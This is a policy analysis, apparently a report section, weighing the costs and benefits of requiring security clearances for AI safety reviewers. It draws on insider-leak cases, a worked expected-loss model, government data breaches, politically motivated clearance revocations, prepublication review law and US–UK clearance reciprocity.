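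Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically, could shorten the time between a change in someone's life and an official response. There is no public count of the alerts that have exposed a leaker, and past cases give some reason for doubt. Only a quarter of the 83 past offenders matched the financial guideline. Setbacks at work contributed to 20 cases but do not appear in police or credit records, and an employer would know about them first.

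Vetting also relies partly on self-reporting. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with Top Secret clearance, had to disclose his foreign contacts, but he changed his Chinese girlfriend's name to a man's on the forms while passing her classified information.

Computer logs can catch what self-reporting misses, though often too late to prevent a leak. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Ian Brinksman, a contractor with Top Secret clearance, with leaking classified reports to his girlfriend, who writes an online newsletter. The FBI's evidence includes database access logs, badge records and phone records, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he viewed reports far outside his duties and that articles reflecting them appeared at least five times in 2026. He has not been convicted.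 If the allegations are true, the logs helped identify him but did not prevent publication.

Logs are even less useful against people who carry out paper or memorise what they read. Of the 45 offenders in the 83-person study whose method is known, 24 carried material out in bags or on their bodies and ten memorised it. An outside reviewer who reads a developer's risk report could do the same. The most effective protection is to show her only what she needs for the review.

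### Linwei Ding and theft from AI companies

The best-known theft of AI secrets involved an employee without a clearance. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files while setting up his own AI company in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

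Google missed the uploads for a year and a half. In December 2023 it detected one that Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the other uploads by searching its network records after it learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

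A clearance requirement would have kept Ding out, but only because he was not an American citizen. It would also have excluded the many Chinese researchers who have stolen nothing. There is no sign that an investigation of his character in 2019 would have revealed a plan he seems to have acted on three years later. Like the cleared offenders, he turned against his employer after taking the job and had permission to see much of what he stole. An alarm triggered by copying files would have been more useful, and Google could have built one without the government's help.

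### Why the two leak rates can't be compared

Dividing the number of known offenders by the number of people with access gives only a rough rate for comparing cleared with uncleared staff. In Herbig's study, 37 people who held clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. With 4.2 million people eligible for classified access in 2015, that is roughly one offender a year for every 3 million cleared people.

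There is no reliable equivalent rate for AI companies, because nobody has counted the employees who can see valuable secrets. One conviction in five years would give a rate about 60 times as high as the one for cleared people if there were 10,000 such employees, but only six times as high if there were 100,000.

The counts of offenders are not comparable either. The government investigates leaks of classified information as crimes, while a company that discovers a leak may quietly dismiss the person to avoid bad publicity. Both counts miss anyone who was never caught. Foreign intelligence services may also value a missile manual and an AI training method differently. Cleared staff often work in guarded buildings where they can't bring a phone, so a lower leak rate among them could result from those restrictions rather than the vetting.

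The AI reviewers most likely to leak may also be unlike the people in these studies. Of the 76 offenders who passed on material or tried to, 63 dealt with a foreign person, organisation or government and only three with journalists. A safety researcher who leaks to warn the public about a dangerous model would have more in common with those three, and three cases are too few to show what vetting would have found.

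A fair comparison would follow cleared and uncleared reviewers doing the same work, with the same files and monitoring, and would record every confirmed breach under one definition. Only a few hundred specialists do this work, and serious leaks are too rare for a study that small to detect a difference. If 1 uncleared reviewer in 1,000 leaked each year and clearances halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year.

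Smaller breaches would be easier to study. METR already logs slips and near misses. If 10% of uncleared reviewers had a recorded slip each year and clearances reduced that to 5%, about 430 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Several evaluators and government institutes could reach that number by combining a few years of records. The study would measure carelessness more than spying. Organisations would also have to be equally honest in recording slips, and a cleared reviewer might not report one for fear of losing her clearance.

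For deliberate leaks, the most practical study would start with known offenders, as the Defense Department's researchers did, but add the comparison group their work lacked. For each offender, researchers would choose several cleared colleagues from the same period with similar jobs and no known violations. Reviewers who did not know who the offenders were would then score everyone's original investigation files against the guidelines. If the offenders' files contained no more warnings than their colleagues', the investigations would have little power to predict leaks among people who pass them. Only the government could run this study, because it holds the files.

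## Whether clearances reduce leak risk or move it elsewhere

Clearing reviewers can lower the chance that one of them leaks a developer's secrets on purpose, but it can also create new places for a leak to start. Whether the evidence is safer depends mostly on how many people read it and where the government keeps its copies. A fair comparison should also include the safety problems that go unnoticed when fewer experts can review the evidence.

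One expression covers all of this:

Expected loss = Σ (*pᵢ* × *hᵢ*) + *m* × *H*

For each person or computer system holding the evidence, the first part multiplies the chance of a leak (*pᵢ*) by the harm it would do (*hᵢ*), then adds up the results. In the second part, *m* is the chance that a serious safety problem exists and nobody qualified gets to see it, and *H* is the harm that would follow.

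A clearance should lower *p* for a reviewer who might steal the evidence, but *p* may rise if the clearance makes her a target. Each government system that holds a copy of the evidence also adds a term to the sum, and *m* rises if uncleared experts are excluded.

### Which risks vetting touches

Hurel and colleagues rate eight risks for each type of access a reviewer might have. The table's last column is inferred from their definition of each risk.

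| Risk | Access they rate as high risk | Does vetting the reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Reading the model's internals, including its weights | Yes, if she is the thief |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of how the developer made it | Training data | Yes, if she passes the knowledge on |
| Tampering with the model | Altering the model | Yes, if she is the one tampering |
| Bypassing safeguards | Querying or altering the model | Partly; finding bypasses may be her job, but vetting could make misuse less likely |
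| Using the model to cause real-world harm | Altering the model | Partly, for the same reason |
| Accidental exposure | Reading the model's internals, training data, test results | Very little |
| Stolen credentials | Computing infrastructure | Very little |
| Access that stays open after the review ends | Altering the model, connected tools, computing infrastructure | Only if she is the one who misuses it |

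The last three risks account for seven of the 13 high ratings. The ratings are indicative, so this count does not mean that those risks cause most leaks. But the recommended controls follow the same pattern. The paper lists personnel screening as a control against model theft and vetting as a control against real-world harm. It recommends hardware security keys and limited permissions for stolen credentials, and logins that expire automatically for lingering access.

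Two of the paper's examples show why. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, a trusted add-on to the business software Salesforce, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. In another case, a contractor left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models publicly accessible online, and a background investigation of the contractor's staff would not have changed who could open it.

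### Company evidence on government computers

A developer that gives its risk reports to an agency has to trust the agency's computers as well as its people. Banks face the same risk when they give information to their regulators. In a letter to bank chief executives, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks in the United States, said that an intruder had read staff emails and attachments, including supervision information supplied by banks. The intruder used a service account with administrator privileges. Such accounts belong to software rather than a person, so vetting bank examiners more thoroughly would not have stopped the attack.

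Hackers spied on more than 100 accounts at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sending information to the agency electronically. InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* reported that banks' regular submissions include assessments of their own computer vulnerabilities. AI developers might react the same way, so a breach could also reduce what reviewers see afterwards.

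CISA, which now helps run the classified cyber benchmark for AI models, had a similar problem with its chemical security system. CISA (2024) told companies that an attacker broke in between 23 and 26 January 2024 and may have accessed their vulnerability assessments, site security plans and information submitted to vet their staff. The agency found no evidence that the attacker took data.

Both systems were unclassified, so the cases are more relevant to copies of company evidence that CAISI might hold than to a model kept inside an NSA facility. Computers approved for Secret material are much harder to reach from the internet. An agency could avoid most of the added risk by reading the developer's files at the developer's office and taking no copies.

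### The 2015 theft of personnel records

Vetting produces a sensitive file on the reviewer herself. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most US background investigations, disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen these files. Two thefts are often confused:

- Hackers took background investigation files in July and August 2014, according to Krebs on Security (2016). OPM concluded that they had stolen the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people, as Christensen (2015), in *OPM Data Breach*, explained for Congress.
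- In December 2014 hackers took 4.2 million personnel records, which concerned current and former federal employees.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority's staff, said that the victims included people who had not applied for vetting themselves. The investigators traced intruders on OPM's network back to 2012. OPM's logs were so poor that the country will never know everything the intruders took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

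A file like this could tell a foreign intelligence service about an AI reviewer's debts, drug use and relatives abroad, which the service could use to put pressure on her. It is harder to show that anyone has used the OPM files this way. In Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, former officials say Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers abroad. But the officials noticed the pattern around 2013, before the hackers took the background files, so those files cannot explain how it began.

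Adding 30 reviewers' files to a database that covers millions of people would hardly change its value, but a leak would matter a great deal to those reviewers. Applicants who never get a clearance also bear this risk, because the government investigates them too. Private background checks also create records, but a reviewer who never fills in Standard Form 86 gives her employer much less information that could leak.

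### Cleared people as recruitment targets

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies, which it linked to suspected Chinese agents. The sites' operators had been recruiting current and former clearance holders, among others, since November 2023. They advertised vague analyst jobs, paid well for reports and then pressed for "insider" information. They used confidentiality agreements to look legitimate. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved.

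That month the domestic security services of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, published by New Zealand's service (NZSIS), says that clearance holders are "particularly at risk" and advises them not to reveal online that they have a clearance. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported that similar websites were still recruiting in July, but it found no firm evidence tying them to Chinese intelligence.

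The risk of leaks continues after a reviewer leaves. The FBI (2018) warned that foreign intelligence services target former clearance holders, partly because these people probably remember classified information. A programme that replaces its reviewers every two years would therefore produce a growing number of former reviewers for those services to approach.

Recruiters have had some success. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026) counted at least five cases in 2025 in which US prosecutors charged current or former government personnel with passing information to foreign intelligence, up from one or two in each of the previous three years. Some of the alleged crimes began as early as 2022, so the rise may partly reflect more active enforcement.

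A reviewer without a clearance would be a target too. Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, reports in *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) that many people who answer fake job advertisements have no direct access to classified information, and that recruiters press them for unclassified material. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named the organisations that review them, so a recruiter could easily search for those organisations' staff. A clearance makes a reviewer more attractive to recruiters, but it also brings security briefings and a duty to report suspicious contacts, which may help the reviewer recognise an approach.

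### Too much trust and too few reviewers

Managers may also become less vigilant around a cleared person, as the National Research Council warned about polygraph screening. Jack Teixeira's supervisors were lenient with him, which is consistent with this, but supervisors also excuse uncleared colleagues, so his case does not prove that the clearance was the reason.

The harm from having fewer reviewers is harder to document, because a problem that nobody notices leaves no record. The best evidence comes from problems that outsiders found. In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and METR's published account of its security measures mentions no government clearances. Hurel and colleagues advise against letting security concerns delay evaluations that matter for safety. A clearance requirement that cut a pool of 1,000 experts to about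 63, as in the rough estimate above, would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

### Ten private reviewers or four cleared ones

Suppose a developer has to choose between two ways of having its evidence reviewed for a year. Ten privately vetted reviewers could work on its premises, or four cleared reviewers could use copies in a government facility. All the numbers below are invented to show how the expression works:

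- A serious leak and a missed safety problem each do 100 points of harm, so a 1% chance of either costs 1 point.
- Each private reviewer has a 0.2% chance of leaking deliberately. Clearances halve this, but recruiters and stolen vetting files add 0.05 percentage points.
- Each reviewer has a 0.4% chance of causing a leak through an accident or a stolen login.
- Hackers have a 2% chance of stealing the government's copy.
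- There is a 10% chance that the developer has overlooked a serious problem. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others.

The comparison leaves out the developer's own computers because they hold the evidence in both cases. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of missing a problem, the chance that all ten private reviewers miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that all four cleared reviewers miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

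| Source of loss (points) | Ten private reviewers, developer's premises | Four cleared reviewers, government copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate leaks | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Extra risk from recruiters and stolen vetting files | 0 | 0.2 |
| Accidents and stolen logins | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Theft of the government's copy | 0 | 2.0 |
| Problems nobody finds | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Total | 7.1 | 8.3 |

The cleared design loses fewer points through leaks (4.2 against 6.0), but mostly because it has six fewer people. If four private reviewers worked on the developer's premises, the total would be 6.5. Clearing those four without moving the evidence would lower the total by only 0.2 points, to 6.3.

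The private design's lead is small enough for several inputs to reverse it. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | When the cleared design does better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that hackers steal the government's copy | 2% | Below about 0.8% |
| Harm from a missed problem, compared with a leak | Equal | Below about 60% of the harm from a leak |
| Accidents and stolen logins, per reviewer in both designs | 0.4% | Above about 0.6% |
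| Deliberate leaks per private reviewer, if clearances still halve them | 0.2% | Above about 0.35% |
| Chance that each reviewer finds a problem | 20% | Below about 4% or above about 33% |
| Deliberate leaks per cleared reviewer | 0.1% | Never, even at zero |

The last row matters most for the clearance proposal because it shows that even perfect vetting would not reverse the ranking. Deliberate leaks are already a small part of the cleared design's losses. The second-to-last row has two thresholds because extra reviewers add little when each one is either very likely to find the problem or almost certain to miss it.

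If access to threat intelligence raised each cleared reviewer's chance of finding a problem from 20% to 27%, the two designs would be about equal. Such a gain is plausible when reviewers test whether a model would help a particular weapons programme. It is much less plausible when they review how the developer's staff respond to worrying behaviour by a model, because secret intelligence would rarely help with that.

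### Secure facilities and monitoring

Supporters of clearances can object that the comparison considers vetting alone. Cleared people usually read secrets in guarded rooms without phones, on computers that log what they open. These controls address accidents and stolen logins, which vetting does little to prevent, and they make the government's copy harder to steal.

With the invented numbers, the two designs would have about the same leak risk if the facility cut accidents and stolen logins among the four cleared reviewers by just over three-quarters. If it also halved the chance that hackers steal the government's copy, cutting accidents and stolen logins by about 15% would be enough.

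The objection is weaker if the developer can provide similar controls itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already supply some evaluators with computers and workspace, and a developer could also provide a guarded room and ban phones from it. If both designs cut accidents and stolen logins by three-quarters, the private design's total would fall to 4.1 points and the cleared design's to 7.1. The private design's total would fall further because accidents were the largest source of loss among its ten reviewers.

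Secure government buildings have also failed to stop determined insiders, as when Nathan Laatsch smuggled out notes, and a developer's guarded room would have the same weakness.

Governments probably have an advantage in defending against foreign states. An intelligence agency may know which hackers are targeting a developer and how they work, and it can run networks that aren't connected to the internet. If the main worry is state-sponsored theft of model weights, a government facility may be safer than a small evaluator's office, though not necessarily safer than keeping the weights at the developer and having reviewers work there.

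The comparison between ten uncleared reviewers and four cleared ones applies only when the developer's own evidence is under review. If a test contains classified information, uncleared reviewers can't take part, so the government has to compare four cleared reviewers with no outside reviewers.

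## Revocation and prepublication review as levers over reviewers

A government can revoke a reviewer's clearance, and American courts rarely examine whether the revocation was justified. Some cleared people must also submit their writing to officials before publishing it. Both powers exist to protect secrets, but since 2025 the Trump administration has used revocation against critics and political opponents. A federal appeals court is considering whether judges can block such revocations.

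There is no public record of a government revoking an AI safety reviewer's clearance or using prepublication review to suppress their findings. This is weak reassurance, because few reviewers seem to hold clearances and agencies rarely announce ordinary revocations.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval base, lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court ruled that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

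The justices said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials who decide whether to grant one must predict whether a person might give away secrets, and the justices thought an outside body without security expertise could not judge that prediction. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its own procedure.

Lower courts soon applied *Egan* to lawsuits as well. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a district court dismissed a woman's due process claim over her revoked clearance because it thought it had no power to hear it. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that officials and scholars read too much into a case that began as a dispute over what Congress intended in a statute. This matters for AI reviewers because the Supreme Court left Congress free to authorise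 outside review of clearance decisions.

### The ordinary appeal and ways round it

A contractor's employee who faces revocation normally goes through four steps:

1. The government sends her a statement of reasons, which lists its concerns.
2. She answers in writing, usually within 20 days, and can ask for a hearing.
3. An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears the case. She can bring a lawyer, present evidence and question the government's witnesses.
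4. The losing side can take the decision to the office's Appeal Board.

The government can avoid this procedure or make it useless. An agency can suspend a reviewer's access immediately, so she may be unable to work for months even if she wins. An agency head can withhold the procedure on national security grounds. An agency can also end her task, so that she no longer needs access and her clearance lapses. She then has nothing to appeal, because nobody has made a finding against her. Since 2025 the president has also ordered revocations directly.

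### Chris Krebs and the law firms

Chris Krebs ran CISA during Trump's first term, until Trump fired him for calling the 2020 election secure. In April 2025 Trump revoked his clearance and told the Justice Department to investigate him. The White House accused Krebs of using CISA to censor online discussion, including posts about Hunter Biden's laptop.

Trump also suspended clearances at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. At least ten SentinelOne employees held clearances, according to Globes' *Trump targets SentinelOne exec in act of revenge*. The company said it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned about a week later to fight the order. No court ruling on his case has been reported.

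In other orders, Trump suspended the clearances of lawyers at several firms and told agencies to end contracts connected with those firms. Four firms sued, and each won in federal district court.

| Firm | Main reason the president gave | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | It worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and hired the company behind a dossier on Trump | Order blocked, May 2025 |
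| Jenner & Block | It rehired Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election | Order blocked, May 2025 |
| WilmerHale | It welcomed back Robert Mueller, who led that investigation | Order blocked, May 2025 |
| Susman Godfrey | It allegedly degraded American elections | Order blocked, June 2025 |

The government appealed. In March 2026 it was ready to drop the case but then changed its mind, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

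### Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid is a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that Trump signed a memorandum in March 2025 declaring that it was no longer in the national interest for Zaid and 14 other people to have access to classified information. Three agencies then revoked Zaid's clearance without a hearing. He could no longer read a complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned away new clients.

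In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction in December 2025 to Zaid, a lawyer whose security clearance had been revoked. Judge Amir Ali found on the evidence so far that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. He ruled that Zaid was likely to win his claims that the government had retaliated against him for protected speech, denied him due process and violated his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The due process claim relied on both the lost clearance and officials' public accusations that Zaid had abused public trust.

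The government appealed in January 2026, and Law360 Pulse's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* reports that the government promised to obey the injunction during the appeal. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May 2026.

The panel does not seem to have ruled yet. Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reported on 19 November that the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, was still speculating about what a divided decision might lead to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* lists Zaid's case as ongoing. So the district court wins stand for now, but the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could reverse them.

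### Why the reason and the procedure matter separately

American courts distinguish between an official's judgement that someone is a security risk and how the official reached it. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit allowed federal employees to challenge intrusive questions on a vetting form, because their claim did not require judges to decide who was trustworthy. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the same court refused to hear an FBI employee's claims, including one about free speech, because they challenged the reasons for revoking a clearance. Zaid won in the district court because no agency had assessed him.

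A reviewer who lost her clearance for criticising the government would have a stronger case if officials skipped the normal revocation process than if they followed it and recorded a false security concern. Judge Ali's order still lets agencies revoke Zaid's clearance through that process for independent reasons.

A reviewer may be unable to challenge an agency's decision in court even if the agency says it was not a clearance denial. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes a man whom the CIA stopped vetting after a psychological evaluation. The CIA said this was not a clearance denial, but an appeals court still refused to hear his discrimination claim because it would have had to judge whether he was a security risk.

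Frank Kendall's case is the closest to that of a critical reviewer. In August 2026, after the former Air Force secretary gave interviews about the new presidential aircraft, the Pentagon alleged that he had disclosed secrets and revoked his eligibility for classified information. Kendall denied it and said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. Unlike Trump's memorandum on Zaid, the Pentagon's statement gave a security reason, so a court would probably be slower to question it. Outsiders cannot check the accusation without seeing the information.

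A dispute over AI safeguards has shown how much weight a stated security reason can carry. After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because it thought the department had acted over a contract term, not the company's advocacy. A California judge had sided with Anthropic in a related case a month earlier. Neither case involved a clearance, and Anthropic is a developer, not a reviewer.

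### The government's case for wide discretion

The government's strongest argument is that wrongly revoking a clearance takes away one person's access, while wrongly keeping one may permanently expose secrets to an enemy. Officials may also need to act before they have proof, and explaining their reasons could expose an informant.

At the May hearing, Clement agreed that a president could deny clearances to supporters of Hezbollah. Judge Neomi Rao replied that courts could not then allow discrimination against those supporters but forbid it against partisan opponents. In her view, both are judgements about whom to trust, which the Constitution leaves to the president.

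The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, went much further in court. He agreed that judges could do nothing if a future Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported that he took the same position on revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation.

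Impeachment and elections would do little for an AI reviewer, because Congress is unlikely to impeach a president over one scientist's clearance and voters may never hear of her. The argument from expertise is strong when a trained adjudicator has examined the person's conduct, and few critics of the 2025 revocations dispute that. It fails when no expert assessed the person, as in Zaid's case.

### How revocation would reach an AI reviewer

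Suppose a cleared employee of the 30-person nonprofit described earlier publishes a report arguing that a government threshold for dangerous models is too lenient, and an agency revokes her clearance.

A reviewer whose clearance is revoked can no longer reread the classified results behind her argument or answer officials who dispute it. She must still keep those results secret, and she will have to disclose the revocation if she applies for another clearance. If she works for a nonprofit that has nobody else cleared to do the work, it may lose the contract too.

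If a reviewer who loses her clearance is also her nonprofit's security officer, the nonprofit could lose its facility clearance unless it finds a cleared replacement. The president could also suspend the clearances of everyone at the nonprofit, as he did at SentinelOne.

A reviewer whose clearance was revoked would keep her access to developers' own files under private contracts. But if developers began to require clearances from all their reviewers, an agency could end a critic's access to every company at once by revoking her clearance.

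Reviewers who have lost nothing might still soften their reports or avoid certain subjects. Some law firms made agreements with the Trump administration instead of suing. One of them, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million in free legal work, and Trump withdrew his order against it. In November, a judge was reported to have ordered the White House to hand over records of those agreements (Knezevich, 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

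Law firms had more at stake than clearances, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how reviewers would act. But a small nonprofit has less money for a lawsuit than a large law firm, and its caution would be harder to detect, because readers can't tell that a paragraph is missing from a safety report and its author might not admit why she left it out.

### Prepublication review

In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review, even though he had agreed to do so when he joined. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still awarded the government everything he had earned from the book, because he had broken his agreement.

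Later cases set some limits but left the system in place:

- In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) the D.C. Circuit held that officials may remove only properly classified material. Judges check the reasons themselves but defer to the agency's expertise.
- In 2020 a judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, because copies had already reached bookshops. Bolton had submitted it nearly six months before publication, and a career official had told him it contained no classified information, but the White House never gave formal approval.
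- In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021) the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a claim by five former officials that the system was too vague and too slow. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

A reviewer's duty to submit her writing for prepublication review depends on which agreements she has signed. Standard Form 312, the basic nondisclosure agreement, does not require her to submit all her writing, but if she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an official before disclosing it. The agreement for compartmented intelligence requires her to submit anything that contains such material or describes activities related to it. The CIA and NSA have broader rules for their own staff and contractors.

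| What she wants to publish | Standard Form 312 only | Compartmented agreement as well |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of a developer's monitoring, based on the company's files and unrelated to her classified work | No need to submit | Probably no need to submit |
| Her own unclassified tests of a model that she also tested for the NSA | Ask about any detail she is unsure of | Submit if the text draws on or describes the intelligence work; safer to submit anyway |
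| An argument that a compartmented government benchmark is too easy | Ask about any detail she is unsure of | Submit |

The case in the second row would cause the most trouble. She may honestly believe that her finding comes only from unclassified tests, while an official suspects that what she learned at the NSA led her to the right question. The official can delete only classified material, so in principle she should be able to publish the finding.

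Delaying a reviewer's report could do more harm than deleting parts of it. The compartmented agreement gives the government 30 working days to respond to a draft. If a reviewer submitted one on 1 December 2026, the response would be due in mid-January, after a 30-day model review that began the same day had ended. The developer would also have to clear its own confidential information, so either it or the government could delay the report.

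If a reviewer published without submitting her work for prepublication review, the penalty in *Snepp*, forfeiting her earnings from the publication, would cost her almost nothing, because safety reports rarely earn money. Losing her clearance would hurt her much more, so the two powers reinforce each other. If officials did delete passages, she could usually publish the rest and show where the gaps were. The former CIA officer Valerie Plame Wilson published her 2007 memoir with blacked-out lines.

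### Testing four safeguards

An agency can punish a reviewer by revoking her clearance on a pretext or by quietly ending her task. The president can also order a revocation himself, and no single safeguard protects against all three.

| Safeguard | Revocation on a pretext | Presidential order | Ending her task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons before revocation | Some help | Only if a statute requires them | None |
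| Independent appeal | Strongest help | Only if a statute requires it | None |
| Several sponsors | Little help | None | Strong help |
| Mixed team of cleared and uncleared reviewers | The team can still publish unclassified findings | The same, unless the order also targets the employer | The same |

Written reasons for a revocation make a pretext harder to sustain, and the government's own lawyers already reject some draft reasons as inaccurate. But agencies can ignore the requirement to give reasons when a president tells them to. Executive orders already entitled Zaid to a written explanation, and the agencies admitted they had not followed the procedure.

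An appeal is more useful if the people who decide it do not work for the agency that revoked the clearance. The administrative judges who hear contractors' cases are Defense Department employees, though they often rule against the government. Congress could create an outside panel for AI reviewers, and Kambli's list of remedies included new legislation. A future administration might still argue that the Constitution does not let Congress limit the president's control of classified information.

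Federal law forbids agencies to use clearances to punish whistleblowers, but it protects reports to recipients such as inspectors general and Congress, so it usually would not protect a reviewer who published her findings. She could strengthen her position by first sending a classified version to an inspector general.

Having several sponsors protects a reviewer's income more than her clearance, because agencies generally accept one another's clearance decisions. Zaid had dealings with several agencies, and the memorandum applied to all of them.

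A team of cleared and uncleared reviewers offers the most practical protection, because it needs no new law and keeps part of the review beyond the government's control. The uncleared members have no clearance to lose and no duty to submit their work for prepublication review. They should finish and date their report before their cleared colleagues see any classified results, so that nobody can plausibly claim it draws on secrets. The team would still lose its classified findings if the government removed the cleared members, and the uncleared members could not say whether those findings were important.

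### Vetting appeals in the UK

In the UK, someone who loses Security Check or Developed Vetting clearance appeals first within the department or organisation concerned, and can then appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body with a judicial chair. The panel can see sensitive evidence that the appellant cannot. It advises the head of the department, who makes the final decision, so it has less formal power than an American administrative judge. Its independence still makes it harder for officials to hide a weak case.

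British courts are also more willing to look at the reasons for a revocation. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his clearance after relatives were arrested in a terrorism investigation, and he brought a claim for race and religious discrimination. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead, but let the government present secret evidence in his absence, with a security-cleared lawyer representing his interests. An American court would probably have refused to hear the claim.

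The British system gives less help to outsiders who want to become reviewers, because its appeals panel is open to existing staff and contractors but not to job applicants. An expert who fails vetting while UK AISI is recruiting her cannot appeal to the panel.

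## Recognition of clearances between the US, the UK and their allies

A British evaluator with Developed Vetting can read US classified information only if a US agency agrees to release it to the UK, and can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees to share it. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that UK AISI had not tested, and the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished with them. None of the published explanations mentioned the vetting of British staff.

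Within the United States, "reciprocity" means that one agency accepts a clearance granted by another. Officials also use the word when one government accepts another's confirmation that a person is cleared, usually for a particular visit or project.

### Between US agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 7* (2018) requires agencies to accept one another's investigations and clearance decisions at the same or a higher level. An agency has five business days to decide whether to accept a clearance and normally cannot ask for a new questionnaire. Before the directive, some agencies insisted on reinvestigating people who were already cleared, a practice the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called one of the most vexatious parts of the system.

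A researcher with a Top Secret clearance from defence work could therefore join a classified test at CAISI without starting again. But CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, could refuse to accept her clearance if:

- it is temporary or limited
- her last investigation is more than seven years old
- officials have learned something new that raises doubts about her
- the earlier agency recorded an exception when it approved her
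- an agency has suspended or revoked her clearance

The seven-year limit could affect more people now that the government has stopped most periodic reinvestigations, although the Director of National Intelligence can relax it. Agencies that require a polygraph can still make an expert take one, and the wait doesn't count towards the five days.

A host agency must accept a visiting expert's active clearance for a meeting, however old the investigation is. This rule does not cover secondments or task forces, so specialists who help CAISI through the TRAINS task force may need a fuller check, depending on how their agencies assign them.

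Agencies do not always follow the spirit of the directive. INSA's *Security Clearance Reciprocity Obstacles and Opportunities*, a paper from an intelligence industry association, argues that the directive leaves agencies too much room for interpretation. Some intelligence agencies turned cleared people away only because a reinvestigation was under way. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity* page says an agency "may accept" an earlier decision, which is weaker than the directive's "shall". A reviewer who is refused cannot use the directive to challenge the refusal in court.

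The directive binds only the US executive branch, so it does not require CAISI to accept Developed Vetting.

### Between governments

The United States and the UK have had a general security agreement since 1961. Each promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as its own, and each vets its own people. When a British official needs to see classified US information, her government sends the US host a formal assurance, usually through its embassy, stating her clearance level, nationality, and the purpose and dates of the visit. The US does not repeat the vetting, but it can refuse the visit.

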